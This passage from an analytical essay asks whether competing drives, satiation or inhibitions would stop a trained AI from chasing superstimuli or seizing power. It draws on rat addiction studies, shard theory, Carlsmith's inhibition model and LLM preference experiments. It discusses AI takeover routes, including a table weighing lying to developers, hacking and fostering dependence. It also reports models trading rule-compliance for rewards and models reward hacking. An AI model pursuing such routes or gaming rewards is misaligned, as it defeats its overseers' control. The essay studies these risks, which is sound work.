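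- a guaranteed reward S, with an optional small bonus for doing the task well
- a 99% chance of whatever cheap thing it wants most, and otherwise the neutral outcome

The developers would adjust S until the AI was roughly indifferent. If the AI values the best cheap outcome at 1 and the neutral outcome at 0, it then values S at 0.99, ignoring the bonus. Suppose the AI wants a high score, the neutral score is 0.6 and the maximum is 1. If every extra point matters equally to the AI, S is a score of 0.996. If extra points matter much less to it as the score rises, a score of 0.8 might be enough.

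Developers would repeat this on many tasks until they could predict S, and then provide it routinely. The method only works for preferences that they can satisfy separately on each task. It can't measure a wish for permanent storage of the model, for example, because developers can't honestly offer to store the model permanently for one task and delete it for the next.

Mallen tried a simple version on Claude Opus 4.6, asking it to explain how the Stamp Act contributed to the American Revolution. In return, the model could have $50 donated to charity, plus $5 for good work, or take a 90% chance of getting whatever cheap thing it most wanted. By Mallen's account, it reluctantly chose the donation in one trial, refused to choose in the other, and generally denied having preferences. Two trials are weak evidence of what the model wants, but they show that the first step of the procedure is difficult.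 An AI may doubt that the offer is real, or be reluctant to admit a preference it thinks developers would dislike.

If the procedure works, the earlier gambling threshold implies that an AI that wants only things that take few resources to provide would rebel only if its chance of success were higher than about 99% of its confidence that developers will keep providing them. Outsiders would also find it harder to bribe the AI. If it also wants to be helpful, that desire may influence it more once its score is safe, much as people find it easier to concentrate when they aren't hungry.

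Satiating the AI this way might also make it lazier. A model that tries again after its code has failed a test ten times may be doing so for the score, and when S is worth 0.99, all the remaining incentives together are worth only 0.01. An AI that cared only about its score should still work for that 0.01, but a real one has other drives, perhaps including one to save effort. Developers could train it to work hard anyway, but Mallen warns that it might then stop being content with what developers can easily give it. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's point that passivity conflicts with usefulness. Mallen answers that an AI that slacks off when its score is nearly guaranteed isn't pursuing score ruthlessly, and so is less likely to seize power for it.

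Mallen accepts that the scheme fails if the AI also has ambitious goals, as in the earlier example where they made up 10% of its motivation. Satisfying the AI's modest desires could even make things worse, just as feeding a population that hates its government may give people more time to organize a revolt. Some ambitions also look easy to satisfy at first. Giving an AI a high score is easy, for example, but the AI might want high scores only because they help it gain lasting power.

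Like Thornley and MacAskill's scheme, this one can't restrain an AI that is nearly certain its rebellion would succeed. A weaker AI might also rebel if it overestimates its chances, and the lottery wouldn't necessarily reveal that overestimate, because the developers state the lottery's odds. Mallen therefore recommends the scheme mainly for earlier systems that couldn't take over and whose main fault is wanting to score well. Developers would rely on those systems for safety research, and a preoccupation with scores could easily spoil that work.

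## How other drives pull animals and people away from a superstimulus

A competing drive can also make people and animals stop before they are satiated. Someone who leaves the table after one helping may be full, or may still be hungry but have a train to catch. One way to tell which is to remove the competing drive. If the train turns out to be an hour late, someone who is still hungry will go back for a second helping, unlike someone who was full.

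### Cocaine or sweet water

In *Intense Sweetness Surpasses Cocaine Reward* (2007), Lenoir, Serre and colleagues let rats choose between cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, which has no calories. One lever delivered an intravenous dose of cocaine, and another gave 20 seconds of access to the sweetened water. Each day a rat tried each lever twice and then made eight choices, ten minutes apart, in which taking one reward meant forgoing the other. The 43 rats in the main group had never had cocaine or sweeteners before. They favored saccharin from the second day, and 94% ended up preferring it.

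These rats chose saccharin even though they wanted cocaine and hadn't had their fill of it. They took about three doses of cocaine a day, including the ones they tried before choosing, whereas rats with unrestricted access take about 30 in the same time. In another group, whose saccharin lever delivered nothing, rats came to prefer the cocaine lever. Rats also chose cocaine over plain water.

Heavy use made little difference. Eleven rats had access to cocaine for six hours a day over 18 days, and their daily intake more than tripled, but none preferred cocaine when they later had the choice. Raising the dose sixfold, to half the amount that causes convulsions, didn't make rats prefer cocaine either.

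Cantin, Lenoir and colleagues (2010), in *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats*, measured how strongly rats preferred sweet water to cocaine by increasing the number of lever presses needed to get the water. Cocaine always took two presses. Rats became indifferent when sweet water took about eight times as many presses as cocaine, and nearly all of them switched to cocaine when it took sixteen times as many. Over five years of experiments in the same laboratory, only 16 of 184 rats preferred cocaine when both took the same number of presses. Three of those 16 were tested further, and they kept choosing cocaine even when they were hungry and the alternative was real sugar.

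When only one reward was available, rats worked about twice as hard for cocaine as for sweet water, but the same rats chose sweet water when they could have either. They worked harder for cocaine partly because it is a stimulant and makes rats press the lever more. When Cantin and colleagues gave another group ten-minute breaks to let each dose wear off, those rats worked about equally hard for both rewards and still chose sweet water. How hard an animal works for a superstimulus on its own is evidently a poor guide to what it will do when it has an alternative.

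Satiation can still shift the balance between two drives. In *Assessing behavioral reallocation after acute environmental manipulations*, Nowak, Estes and colleagues (2025) gave four rats unlimited sugar pellets for ten minutes just before a choice session. The rats then chose sugar less often and may have taken more cocaine, though that increase was not statistically significant.

### Why sweet water wins

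Timing seems to explain much of rats' preference for sweet water over cocaine, because cocaine takes longer to act. Lenoir and colleagues tested this by delaying the saccharin by up to 18 seconds, and rats still preferred it. But Canchy, Girardeau and colleagues (2021) found in *Pharmacokinetics trumps pharmacodynamics during cocaine choice* that cocaine takes tens of seconds to affect dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward. When they delayed both rewards by increasing amounts, rats shifted to cocaine.

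It may seem odd that an equal delay could reverse a preference. A common formula for the effect of delay on value is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the size of the reward, D is the delay in seconds and k measures impatience. Suppose that cocaine is twice as rewarding as sweet water but takes 50 seconds to act, and that k is 0.2. These numbers are invented, but they reproduce both results.

| Added delay | Value of sweet water | Value of cocaine |
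|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 18 seconds, for sweet water only | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| 45 seconds, for both | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 120 seconds, for both | 0.04 | 0.06 |

Sweet water is more attractive at first because it arrives quickly, but it loses this advantage once both rewards are delayed. If value instead shrank by a fixed percentage every second, delaying both rewards equally would never change which one is worth more.

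Canchy and colleagues conclude that cocaine is an abnormally large reward and that rats choose sweet water over it only because cocaine's reward comes late. This protection is rather weak because it depends on impatience. In the example, a more patient rat, with a discount rate (k) of 0.01, would have chosen cocaine from the start, at a value of 1.33 against 1 for sweet water.

The rats had also exchanged one superstimulus for another. Lenoir and colleagues suggest that very sweet drinks are themselves superstimuli, and speculate that sugary diets act as an "unsuspected, though highly costly, shield" against drug addiction. A rat that chooses saccharin over cocaine takes less of the drug, but it gets no calories from the saccharin.

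### Company instead of drugs

Social contact is a more natural alternative to a drug. Marco Venniro and colleagues at the US National Institute on Drug Abuse tested whether rats would choose it over drugs in *Volitional social interaction prevents drug addiction in rat models* (2018). *The impact of social variables in preclinical models of cocaine abuse* (Nader, 2021) describes the procedure. Rats first learned to press a lever that opened a sliding door and gave them 60 seconds with another rat. They then learned to press for intravenous heroin or methamphetamine, and finally they chose between the drug and time with the other rat.

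According to NIDA's *Rats Prefer Social Interaction to Heroin or Methamphetamine* (2019), rats chose social contact over the drug more than 90% of the time, even after many days of taking methamphetamine. Loneliness doesn't explain this, because NIDA (2018) reports the same choice in rats that lived with other rats. Rats with signs of addiction were likely to go back to the drug only when the experimenters punished social contact or delayed it long enough.

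NIDA's figures suggest that a competing reward can limit craving for a drug even after that reward is gone. When experimenters simply took methamphetamine away, rats increasingly sought it. In a half-hour test, females pressed the lever about 25 times on the first day of abstinence and 38 times on day 15, and males went from about 15 to 35. Rats that had given up the drug for company pressed about 20 times on both days and about 26 times on day 45. They still wanted the drug, but their craving grew little if at all.

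Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Social reward outcompetes drug seeking dopaminergic ensembles to prevent relapse*, found a possible mechanism in the midbrain of male rats by which company reduces drug seeking. Of 380 dopamine cells tracked across sessions, 22% responded only when the rat sought cocaine, 17% only when it touched another rat, and 9% in both situations. The drug-seeking cells and the social cells inhibited each other. Spending half an hour with two young rats also made rats seek less cocaine or heroin when tested alone straight afterwards. Toy rats and anesthetized rats had no such effect. Drives can therefore compete inside the brain even when they aren't competing for the animal's time.

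Rats don't always choose company over drugs, though. Venniro, Panlilio and colleagues (2021), in *The protective effect of operant social reward on cocaine self-administration*, found that rats also preferred company to cocaine, but less so when they had to work harder or wait longer for it, and some rats changed their choices much more than others. The competing reward also has to be enjoyable. When Papastrat, Lis and colleagues (2023), in *Social odor choice buffers drug craving*, damaged rats' sense of smell, which rats rely on in social contact, the rats preferred cocaine to company.

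Alcohol is the clearest counterexample. Augier, Schwabl and colleagues (2022), in *Wistar rats choose alcohol over social interaction in a discrete-choice model*, found that 28 of 32 rats preferred alcohol to time with a cagemate. In a later experiment, rats that had lived alone for weeks pressed more than twice as often for company as rats housed in groups, but when they had to choose, both groups took alcohol about 96% of the time. Rats kept choosing alcohol even when it required 10 to 16 times as many presses. Yet the same laboratory had earlier found that only about 15% of rats chose alcohol over saccharin. Augier's and Venniro's laboratories used different strains of rat, which may partly explain their different results.

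The wish for company can also pull people toward a drug, and many drink more at parties than they would at home. Nader describes an experiment in which rats with access to cocaine could see a neighbor. They took the most when the neighbor was also taking it and the least when the neighbor had none. *Social Contact Reinforces Cocaine Self-Administration in Young Adult Male Rats* found that company can strengthen drug taking when it comes together with cocaine.

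### Rat Park

The most famous experiment on this subject is Rat Park, which the Canadian psychologist Bruce Alexander and colleagues ran in the late 1970s. They put 16 to 20 rats of both sexes, along with balls and wheels, in a colony with 200 times the floor area of a standard laboratory cage. Other rats lived alone in small cages. Both groups could drink plain water or sweetened water containing morphine. The caged rats drank far more morphine than the colony rats, and in one condition caged males drank 19 times as much as colony males.

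Attempts to repeat the result have had mixed success. Petrie (1996) found no comparable effect of housing and suggested that genetic differences between the rats might explain the discrepancy. Bozarth, Murray and Wise (1989) found that isolation could affect how much heroin rats took, but rats living in groups also injected heroin and cocaine. Nader cites five studies in which rodents isolated in adolescence took more cocaine as adults than those raised in groups. Isolation probably increases drug use in many settings, but the difference may be much smaller than in the original experiment.

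Even if the original result is right, competing drives may not explain it. The colony rats may have avoided morphine because it interfered with play and mating. But morphine may also have relieved the misery of living in a small cage, in which case the colony rats had less reason to take it. Addiction Professional, a trade publication, describes Venniro's method as completely different from Rat Park. In Venniro's experiments, each rat chose between company and a drug at every trial, whereas Alexander decided which rats had company.

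### Competing rewards in people

Experiments with people have had broadly similar results to those with rats. Nowak and colleagues describe studies in which people chose between cocaine and money, and took more cocaine as the money became harder to earn. Some treatment programs use this competition between rewards by giving small prizes for drug-free tests. The community reinforcement approach, which NIDA counts among the best-supported behavioral treatments, helps patients build a new social circle and find other rewards that drug use would put at risk.

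Cantin and colleagues explain the low relapse rate among Vietnam veterans in the same way, arguing that the soldiers had taken heroin because the war offered few other rewards. This may be part of the explanation, but so much else changed when the soldiers came home that their case can't show how much the other rewards contributed.

### When technology settles the conflict

One drive restrains another only as long as the two conflict. Suppose someone values the first can of soda in a day at 5, the next at 4, and the ones after that at 3, 2, 1 and 0. Worry about their weight subtracts 2.5 from the value of each can of ordinary soda. They stop after three cans because the worry outweighs their enjoyment of a fourth. If diet soda tastes the same and causes no worry, they drink five cans and stop only because of satiation. They now get more sweetness and almost no calories.

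Sucralose settles a conflict between the wish for sweetness and the wish to avoid calories. Contraception settles a similar conflict between the wish for sex and the wish to limit births. A couple who wanted sex but no more children once had to compromise, and often had another child anyway. Reliable contraception lets them have as much sex as they like without having more children. It weakens neither wish, but it removes the connection between sex and births that the old compromise partly kept.

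A reader commenting on *Indirect lessons from human alignment*, by the blogger dynomight, infers that people have evolved an aversion to superstimuli in certain areas. The reader thinks most people would happily eat a calorie-free snack that tasted like M&Ms. The reader also says that a pill for the sensations of sex without children would be socially acceptable, but that a pill for the joys of parenthood without a child sounds deeply wrong to most people.

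A simpler explanation is that people would refuse the pill because it fails to give them what they want. Sucralose provides the taste that people who like sweetness mostly want, but a person who wants a child wants somebody to exist, which no pill provides. This explanation doesn't require any special aversion to superstimuli. People do seem to accept partial substitutes for friendship, since dynomight suggests that television is one reason adults don't make more effort to find friends.

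Contraception more clearly moves people away from evolution's target than sucralose does. Limiting births can help reproduction if it leaves more food and attention for the children a couple already has, but many couples now stop at one or two children when they could easily feed five. Sucralose moves people away from nourishment, but given the reviewer dvd's point about sugar and obesity, it may not move them away from reproductive success.

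### Whether human drives add up to reproductive success

Particular human drives no longer serve reproduction, and even together, our drives don't add up to a drive for reproductive success. dynomight scores how strongly modern people pursue seven goals that helped our ancestors reproduce, including food, safety, status and parenting. The average is 8.2 out of 10, with 7 for parenting, though dynomight admits to making the numbers up. But if people were pursuing reproductive success itself, far more of them would donate sperm and eggs. Hardly anyone envies the Dutch donor who may have 1,000 biological children.

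Soares uses a similar standard. He asks whether people choose whichever available option would most increase their inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the number of copies of their genes that they and their relatives pass on. Loving one's children doesn't meet this standard. Soares expects most parents would still love children who somehow exchanged their genomes for silicon, and wouldn't feel that nearly everything of value had been lost. Few people would agree to die so that something else could use their atoms to spread their genes. Soares treats as a further, more debatable claim the idea that an AI that cared about goodness only as much as people care about fitness would create a bad future.

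Jacob Cannell, in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, measures success by how many copies of human genes exist. By this measure, humans score more than 10,000 times as high as a typical great ape species. Cannell thinks it doesn't matter whether individuals aim at this number, or whether many of them use condoms, as long as the species does well. Failure would be a species becoming too intelligent to reproduce and dying out, and nobody has found the ruins of such a species. Cannell notes that contraception is thousands of years old, and that if too few people wanted children, the genes of those who did would become more common.

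Commenters on Cannell's post object that natural selection favors genes that become more common relative to other genes in the same population, rather than large numbers as such. Suppose couples who carry a certain gene have 0.2 more children than other couples, but every couple has 0.1 fewer children for each tenth of the population that carries it. The gene will spread until everyone has it. If couples had two children each before it appeared, they will then average only 1.2, and the population will shrink by 40% every generation. Selection therefore favors this gene even though it does disastrously by Cannell's count.

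Cannell replies that a measure can't be evolution's goal if a gene that wipes out its own species scores highest on it. He thinks selection also acts on groups and species, which favors defenses against such genes. His critics answer that selection within a population is far stronger. They add that if we define evolution's goal as whatever it happened to produce, it could never have failed to reach that goal.

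Soares and Cannell could both be right about people, since a species can become very numerous without its members trying to spread their genes. But Cannell's count is weaker evidence that human drives will keep leading to reproduction as people's options grow. Much of the population growth of the past two centuries came from fewer deaths, while births per woman fell. One of Cannell's commenters puts the world average at 2.3 children per woman, slightly above the 2.1 needed for a stable population, and many rich countries below 2.1. The commenter expects groups that have more children to replace those that have fewer. Such genetic selection would take many generations, and the contraceptive pill has been on sale for fewer than three.

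## Whether competing motives would hold back a trained AI

Rats gave up cocaine for sweet water because they wanted both and could have only one. An AI would show this kind of restraint only if training left it with several competing motives. In 2022, Alex Turner and Quintin Pope proposed shard theory, which argues that people acquire their values in roughly this way, by learning from rewards. Turner expects the same of AI trained on rewards.

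### What reward does to a learner

*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary from CHAI, where Turner was then a postdoc, defines shards as influences on decisions, formed by rewards and activated in particular contexts. Suppose someone tells a joke and a friend smiles. The smile triggers reward in the brain, which strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to see the friend. After enough smiles, the person has a friendship shard, which is active around friends but not while doing a tax return.

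Turner and Pope also describe a baby that likes juice. At first it only grabs juice that it can see. One day it happens to turn around, finds juice behind it and drinks, and the reward strengthens turning around as well as grabbing. Later the baby learns to plan. If it kept turning from the juice to a friendly adult and back, it would get neither, so learning favors plans that take several shards into account. The juice shard pushes for plans that lead to juice, and other shards push for or against the same plans, a process Turner and Pope call bidding.

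On this view, reward builds the shards, but no shard has to want reward. Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, imagines a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever it puts trash in a can. In one of the simplest methods for training such a robot, each action changes the numbers θ inside its network by

Δθ = α R ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s, R is the reward that followed, and α is a small constant. The last factor is the direction of change that makes the action likelier. The reward determines only how far the numbers move in that direction. The robot therefore becomes likelier to put trash in cans. If it has never pressed the button itself, no update has directly strengthened pressing it, even if the robot knows what the button does.

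Turner contrasts this with value iteration, a method that provably finds the most rewarding behavior. It repeatedly updates its estimate of each situation's value using the values of the situations that can follow. Suppose ordinary life gives a reward of 1 a day, the nearest cocaine is 30 days' travel away and gives a single reward of 1,000, and each day of delay reduces value by 10%. Staying at home is worth 10 in total and setting off is worth about 42, so the agent sets off. Most people who know about cocaine don't seek it out. Turner's explanation is that the guarantee depends on conditions that real learners don't meet, such as trying every possible action at least once, which would soon kill them.

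This explanation fits people who have never taken cocaine better than people who have. Turner accepts that an AI that hit the button early in training would become more likely to hit it again. He recommends keeping the button away from the AI until it can foresee the consequences, much as parents should keep cocaine away from a baby. But the soldiers who used heroin in Vietnam could foresee at least some of the consequences, and most still developed symptoms of dependence.

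Turner also thinks that most people who aren't very hungry would rather have the pleasure of eating pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. This concession is awkward because it puts people fairly close to wanting the reward itself.

People disagree about how far the argument applies to modern AI. In a note added in 2023, Turner says that the essay addresses a family of training methods called model-free policy gradients. According to *When is reward ever the optimization target?*, the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of other algorithms. Language models often find ways to score well without doing their task, which seems to support Gwern's view. Turner, who writes online as TurnTrout, answers that these models are nearly always finding unintended solutions, such as writing a test's expected answers directly into a program, which differs from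 seeking reward for its own sake.

Even if Turner is right, the superstimulus argument still stands, because it depends only on the AI having proxy drives. A robot with a shard for putting trash in cans could empty the can onto the floor and fill it again all day. An objector could still use shard theory to argue that the robot's other shards, which might include one for clean floors, would hold it back.

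### A decision with three shards

Suppose an AI assistant has one shard for being thanked, one for finishing tasks and one for catching errors. It discovers that it can run a program that simulates grateful users. These simulated users are a superstimulus for the first shard because they are more grateful than any real user. The numbers below are invented bids for and against three ways the AI could spend a day.

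| Shard | Ordinary work | Simulated thanks all day | Simulated thanks while a copy does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being thanked | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| Finishing tasks | 4 | −6 | 4 |
| Catching errors | 2 | −3 | 2 |
| Total | 9 | 1 | 16 |

If the AI can choose only between the first two options, competing motives do hold it back from the simulation. The simulation would satisfy the shard for thanks more than three times as much as the other option, but it would displace what the other two shards favor, and together they outweigh the shard for thanks.

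The restraint in this example is fragile. If the simulated users were grateful enough to raise the bid from 10 to 19, the simulation would win by 10 to 9. It would also win on a day without any tasks, when nothing activated the shards that oppose it. And if the AI can have a copy of itself do the work, the conflict disappears, just as switching to diet soda removes the conflict between sweetness and weight. People's drives compete for time because people can't be at a party and asleep at once. Software that can run many copies has much less of this problem, although the copies still compete for computing power.

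### How shards might settle their conflicts

Adding up the bids is a simplification, and much depends on what an AI does instead. Turner had sketched a way to train an AI to want to make diamonds, and Soares raised several doubts. An AI trained only to reach diamonds would never learn to think. Once its tasks required thought, the rewards would also strengthen motives that had little to do with diamonds, such as understanding the world or using memory efficiently. Its interest in diamonds might also be mixed with an interest in glittering things or in being near diamonds.

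Soares worries most about what happens once the AI starts to reflect and resolve its internal conflicts. Most people couldn't bring themselves to kill a hundred thousand people one by one, but a person can drop a nuclear bomb. Someone who noticed this inconsistency might decide to care more about people they can't see, or less about those they can. Soares also imagines someone who loves mocking a rival group but feels slightly uneasy about it. The enjoyment is much stronger than the unease, but that doesn't mean it will survive reflection. Similarly, we could know every bid in the table and still not know which of the assistant's shards would affect its decisions after it reflects.

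Turner replied that loudness is at least some evidence of endorsement, since people are more likely to endorse things they often enjoy than things they don't. To last, a shard also has to be active in many situations, including reflection. If a strong diamond shard is active while the AI considers a new set of goals, it will weigh against any set that leads to fewer diamonds. Turner accepted that shards can disappear, but thought this happens for understandable reasons, such as a direct clash with stronger shards. Soares's example fits this description quite well, because many other shards might support the unease.

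Turner also distinguished conflicts between shards' goals from competition for resources. A shard that values diamonds and a shard that values staples both need matter and energy, but neither disvalues the other's product. They could bargain to turn some comets into diamonds and others into staples.

Such a bargain would do little to support the objection from human restraint. The AI would turn fewer comets into diamonds than if it cared only about diamonds, but it would still use every comet. Competition between shards limits each shard's share of the resources without limiting the total used, as was also the case for the AI with two logarithmic preferences.

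Other critics think shard theory leaves out the most important step. It begins with simple rules, such as going toward a diamond when one is nearby, and ends with shards that have beliefs and negotiate with each other, but it doesn't explain how the rules become negotiators. The old puzzle of how a bundle of habits turns into a rational agent therefore remains, and now applies to each shard. One critic adds that shard theorists are so keen to reject the picture of AI as a rational maximizer that they neglect how a maximizer might emerge from shards. Concern for other people's welfare, for instance, starts as a set of habits and sometimes grows into a systematic moral theory.

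Turner agreed that there was a substantial gap, but pointed to one detailed attempt to fill it and to unpublished work on how shards might plan. Turner had also moved from theory to experiments, and reported that a network trained to solve mazes contained several situational shards. This supports the first half of the account, but the restraint of a highly capable AI depends mostly on the second half, for which there is much less evidence.

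### Motives that rule out actions

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join Anthropic, proposed in 2025 that safety need not depend on a favorable balance among an AI's desires. He thinks AIs trained by present methods may well have strange motives, but that such an AI could still refuse to deceive its developers, to resist shutdown or to seize power. The motives that matter most for safety would then be about the AI's own actions. An AI averse to lying in this sense wouldn't lie now even to prevent itself from telling five lies later, because it isn't trying to minimize the number of lies.

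Carlsmith describes an AI's incentive to go rogue with four factors:

- satisfaction, or how happy the AI is with the best option that isn't rogue
- inhibition, or how averse it is to the actions that a rogue plan would require
- failure aversion, or how much it wants to avoid the results of a failed attempt
- ambition, or how much it wants the power it could gain

These fit naturally into Shulman's inequality for when an AI will try to seize resources. There, C was the value of cooperating, S of success and F of failure. If I is the cost to the AI of doing something it is averse to, whether or not the plan works, it will try only if its chance of success p satisfies

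p > (C + I − F) / (S − F)

A satisfied AI places a high value on not rebelling (C), an AI that dreads failure places a low value on a failed rebellion (F), and an ambitious one values a successful rebellion (S) far above C. Suppose S is 1, C is 0.6 and F is 0. Without inhibition, the AI would rebel at any chance of success above 60%. Suppose it also has three routes to power, each with a 70% chance of success.

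| Route | Inhibition | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to its developers | 0.5 | More than 110%, so never |
| Breaking into other computers | 0.3 | More than 90% |
| Making honest deals until everyone depends on it | 0.05 | More than 65% |

The AI rejects the first two routes and takes the third. This illustrates the "nearest unblocked neighbor" worry that an agent barred from one route will find the closest permitted route to the same end. Developers could train an aversion to the third route too, but there may be a fourth. Carlsmith accepts that this argument applies even to an AI with ideal human scruples if it has enough easy routes to power, because it could take over without violating those scruples.

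Carlsmith also proposes blocking some routes to takeover by limiting what the AI has access to. The AI's motives then have to restrain it only on the routes that remain, and a serious chance of failure gives the other factors some weight in its decision. Carlsmith thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly assume that takeover would have almost no downside for the AI, in which case any ambition at all would be enough to motivate it.

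Choosing how strong to make the inhibition is also difficult. If it is too weak, a large enough prize will outweigh it. If it is absolute, the AI may refuse useful work because of a tiny risk of breaking a rule. Carlsmith's best guess is that inhibitions should have a large but finite weight, so some prize could always overcome them.

The part of the proposal most relevant to superstimuli is its claim that an AI can use a concept to rule out actions without searching for the action that fits the concept best. Suppose an AI cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs in some odd cases. If the AI searched for the most schmonest action possible, it might well find something bizarre, just as a search for the sweetest possible substance leads a long way from fruit. But an honest person usually just rules out lies and then chooses on other grounds. To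 do the same, an AI only has to recognize lies. Carlsmith compares this to recognizing photographs of cats, which is much less demanding than producing the most cat-like image possible. Image models recognize cats well enough even though their concept of a cat isn't quite the same as ours.

This seems right, but a filter can fail if something else in the AI is searching for gaps in it. The third route in the table results from such a search. Carlsmith acknowledges this pressure and accepts that strange motives make an AI's behavior in new situations harder to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence would constantly be in unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith hopes developers can avoid the largest jumps by making an AI more capable only while it has no chance to go rogue, and then testing it extensively. Even so, he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs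 with strange drives, and wants less capable ones to help find a better method.

Inhibition protects other people but doesn't necessarily limit how much an AI pursues a superstimulus. The trash robot could be firmly averse to harming anyone and still refill its can all day. Some of Carlsmith's other examples are closer to ordinary competition between drives. An AI that wants paperclips in the long run and staples in the next five minutes may just make the staples.

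Carlsmith also questions whether an AI will have many motives, since some researchers expect an AI that cares only about something like reward. Such an AI would weaken both sides' arguments, because Yudkowsky and Soares rely on the number of motives to argue that at least one will be insatiable, and the objector needs several motives that can compete.

### What language models do when motives conflict

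Experiments on language models give some idea of whether they have motives that compete. The 2025 Utility Engineering study, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, asked models to choose between pairs of hypothetical states of the world. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, explains that if a model's choices are consistent enough, researchers can summarize them by giving each option a number, its utility. In a later version of the method, each option has an average utility μ and a spread σ, because models don't always choose the same way. On the usual assumption that utilities vary along a bell curve,

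P(A chosen over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the averages are 1 and 0 and both spreads are 1, the model chooses A about 76% of the time.

Such a ranking describes single choices, so it is not evidence of restraint or escalation. It doesn't show whether a model that had already received A nine times would prefer it as strongly as it did at first.

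*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) came closer to real conflicts by making 20 models perform the tasks they chose. When tasks were tedious, such as putting words in alphabetical order, models picked shorter ones than when tasks were creative. They preferred tasks whose ideal answers resembled what they write when left to themselves, and they avoided questions where an honest answer would be helpful but unwelcome. So the models have dispositions that conflict with being as useful as possible. Such dispositions could form a basis for restraint, but the experiment didn't test them against a superstimulus.

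In a simpler test, a model has to choose between points and pleasure. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) describes a game in which the model picks 1, 2 or 3. In one version, the prompt promises a momentary feeling of pleasure for choosing 2 and gives its strength either as a number from 1 to 10 or as a description from "extremely mild" to "exhilarating". *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) reports a preliminary run of this task in which Google's Gemma 2 9B, a small model, was instructed to maximize points. The model gave up points for pleasure in 486 of 497 valid answers when the strength was a number, but it mostly maximized points when the strength was a description.

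A model weighing pleasure against points should have taken the points when the pleasure was slight. Gemma hardly ever did so in the numerical version, although the scale went down to 1. It also avoided pain in all 498 valid answers when the pain had a number. That looks like escalation in one wording and restraint in the other, so the result is better evidence of sensitivity to wording than of a stable motive. Williams similarly criticizes research on AI feelings in general for not adequately separating feelings from preferences, value judgments or role-play.

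Gambling provides clearer evidence of escalation. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?* (2025), six models played a slot machine, betting either a fixed amount or an amount they chose. When they could choose, five of the six used more language about winning back losses. In decisions that followed a loss, the increase in five models was between 4.8 and 17.7 percentage points. Giving the models a goal in the prompt increased such language over whole games in all six.

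The study also tracked LLaMA-3.1-8B's bets as a share of its remaining money. The share rose much faster toward the end of games when the model could choose its bets. The model also went bankrupt more often, and this gap persisted across 16 combinations of prompts and randomness settings. Some of the gap may be arithmetic, because a gambler with $100 needs at least ten losses to go broke when betting $10 at a time, but only one when allowed to bet everything. Arithmetic doesn't explain why the model raised its bets relative to its balance, or why its text mentioned recovering losses more often. Like the failures in the set-point experiments, this behavior may come from copying a pattern, here that of human gamblers in the training data, rather than from a strong desire for money.

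The closest thing to a superstimulus experiment on AI is reported in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026). The researchers, led by Richard Ren, started with images of random noise and repeatedly adjusted the pixels to raise a model's preference for them. The resulting images, which they call euphorics, still look like noise to people, but models describe them as kittens, baby pandas or a smiling woman holding a baby. According to *AI “Euphorics” Experiments* (2026), an article about the study, models ranked these images above 97% to 100% of 644 text descriptions, including one in which cancer is cured. An image made for one model has little or no effect on another. The superstimulus argument would predict that a search for whatever best satisfies a learned preference finds images like these, although here the researchers did the searching, not the models.

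Each model then chose repeatedly among four options that looked alike. One led to euphoric images, one to pleasant ordinary images, one to unpleasant ordinary images, and one to images designed to be as unwelcome as possible. The model had to try each option in the first four rounds and could choose freely after that. Over 100 rounds, three models chose the euphoric option far more often than the 25% expected by chance.

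| Model | Rounds in which it chose the euphoric option |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 VL 32B | 61% |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 82% |
| Qwen 3 VL 32B | 78% |

The remaining choices don't establish that the models held back. Even an agent that never tires of anything would sometimes choose worse options if it followed the exploration formula from the example of the video game and the guitar. If one option gave it a reward of 1 and three others gave nothing, it would choose the best option about 82 times in 100 rounds. If the best option gave only 0.5, it would do so about 64 times. Exploration alone could therefore produce numbers like these.

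The result does not establish the human-like addiction that Gioino (2026) describes in *Addiction, emotional distress, dread of dull tasks*, a report in Fortune. The models did keep coming back, which counts against strong satiation, but totals over 100 rounds can't show whether they came back more and more often. They also had to give up only other images. Human addicts give up jobs and friends, and most of the rats in the cocaine experiments gave up the drug for a different kind of reward. A closer test would offer useful work as the alternative and vary its value. *The Pain Axis* (2026) uses a similar design, giving three language models a button that ends a pain-like state and offering them increasingly valuable alternatives to pressing it.

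Another part of the wellbeing study tested the preferred images against a competing motive. The researchers gave models unsafe requests, which safety training teaches them to refuse, and offered euphoric images as a reward for complying. Models complied more often than when offered neutral images, but usually by no more than 10 percentage points and in most cases by less than 5. This is the best evidence of restraint in any of these experiments, because images that ranked above a cure for cancer seldom led a model to break a rule. The models' aversion to unsafe requests may be strong, as Carlsmith would hope, or their preference for the images may be weaker than the rankings suggested.

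## How people's judgments about their own desires hold them back

People often have opinions about their own desires. A smoker can crave a cigarette but throw the packet away because they dislike the craving, which therefore lacks their reflective endorsement. A competing drive can hold an animal back without any such opinion, as when rats give up cocaine for sweet water.

### Three addicts

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt (1971) calls a desire to do something a first-order desire, and a desire to have some desire a second-order desire. A person can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and would like to feel a craving for their drug, to understand them better, but doesn't want to take it. Frankfurt is more interested in cases where someone wants a particular desire to determine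 what they do, as when a person wants their desire to concentrate on their work to override every distraction. He calls this a second-order volition.

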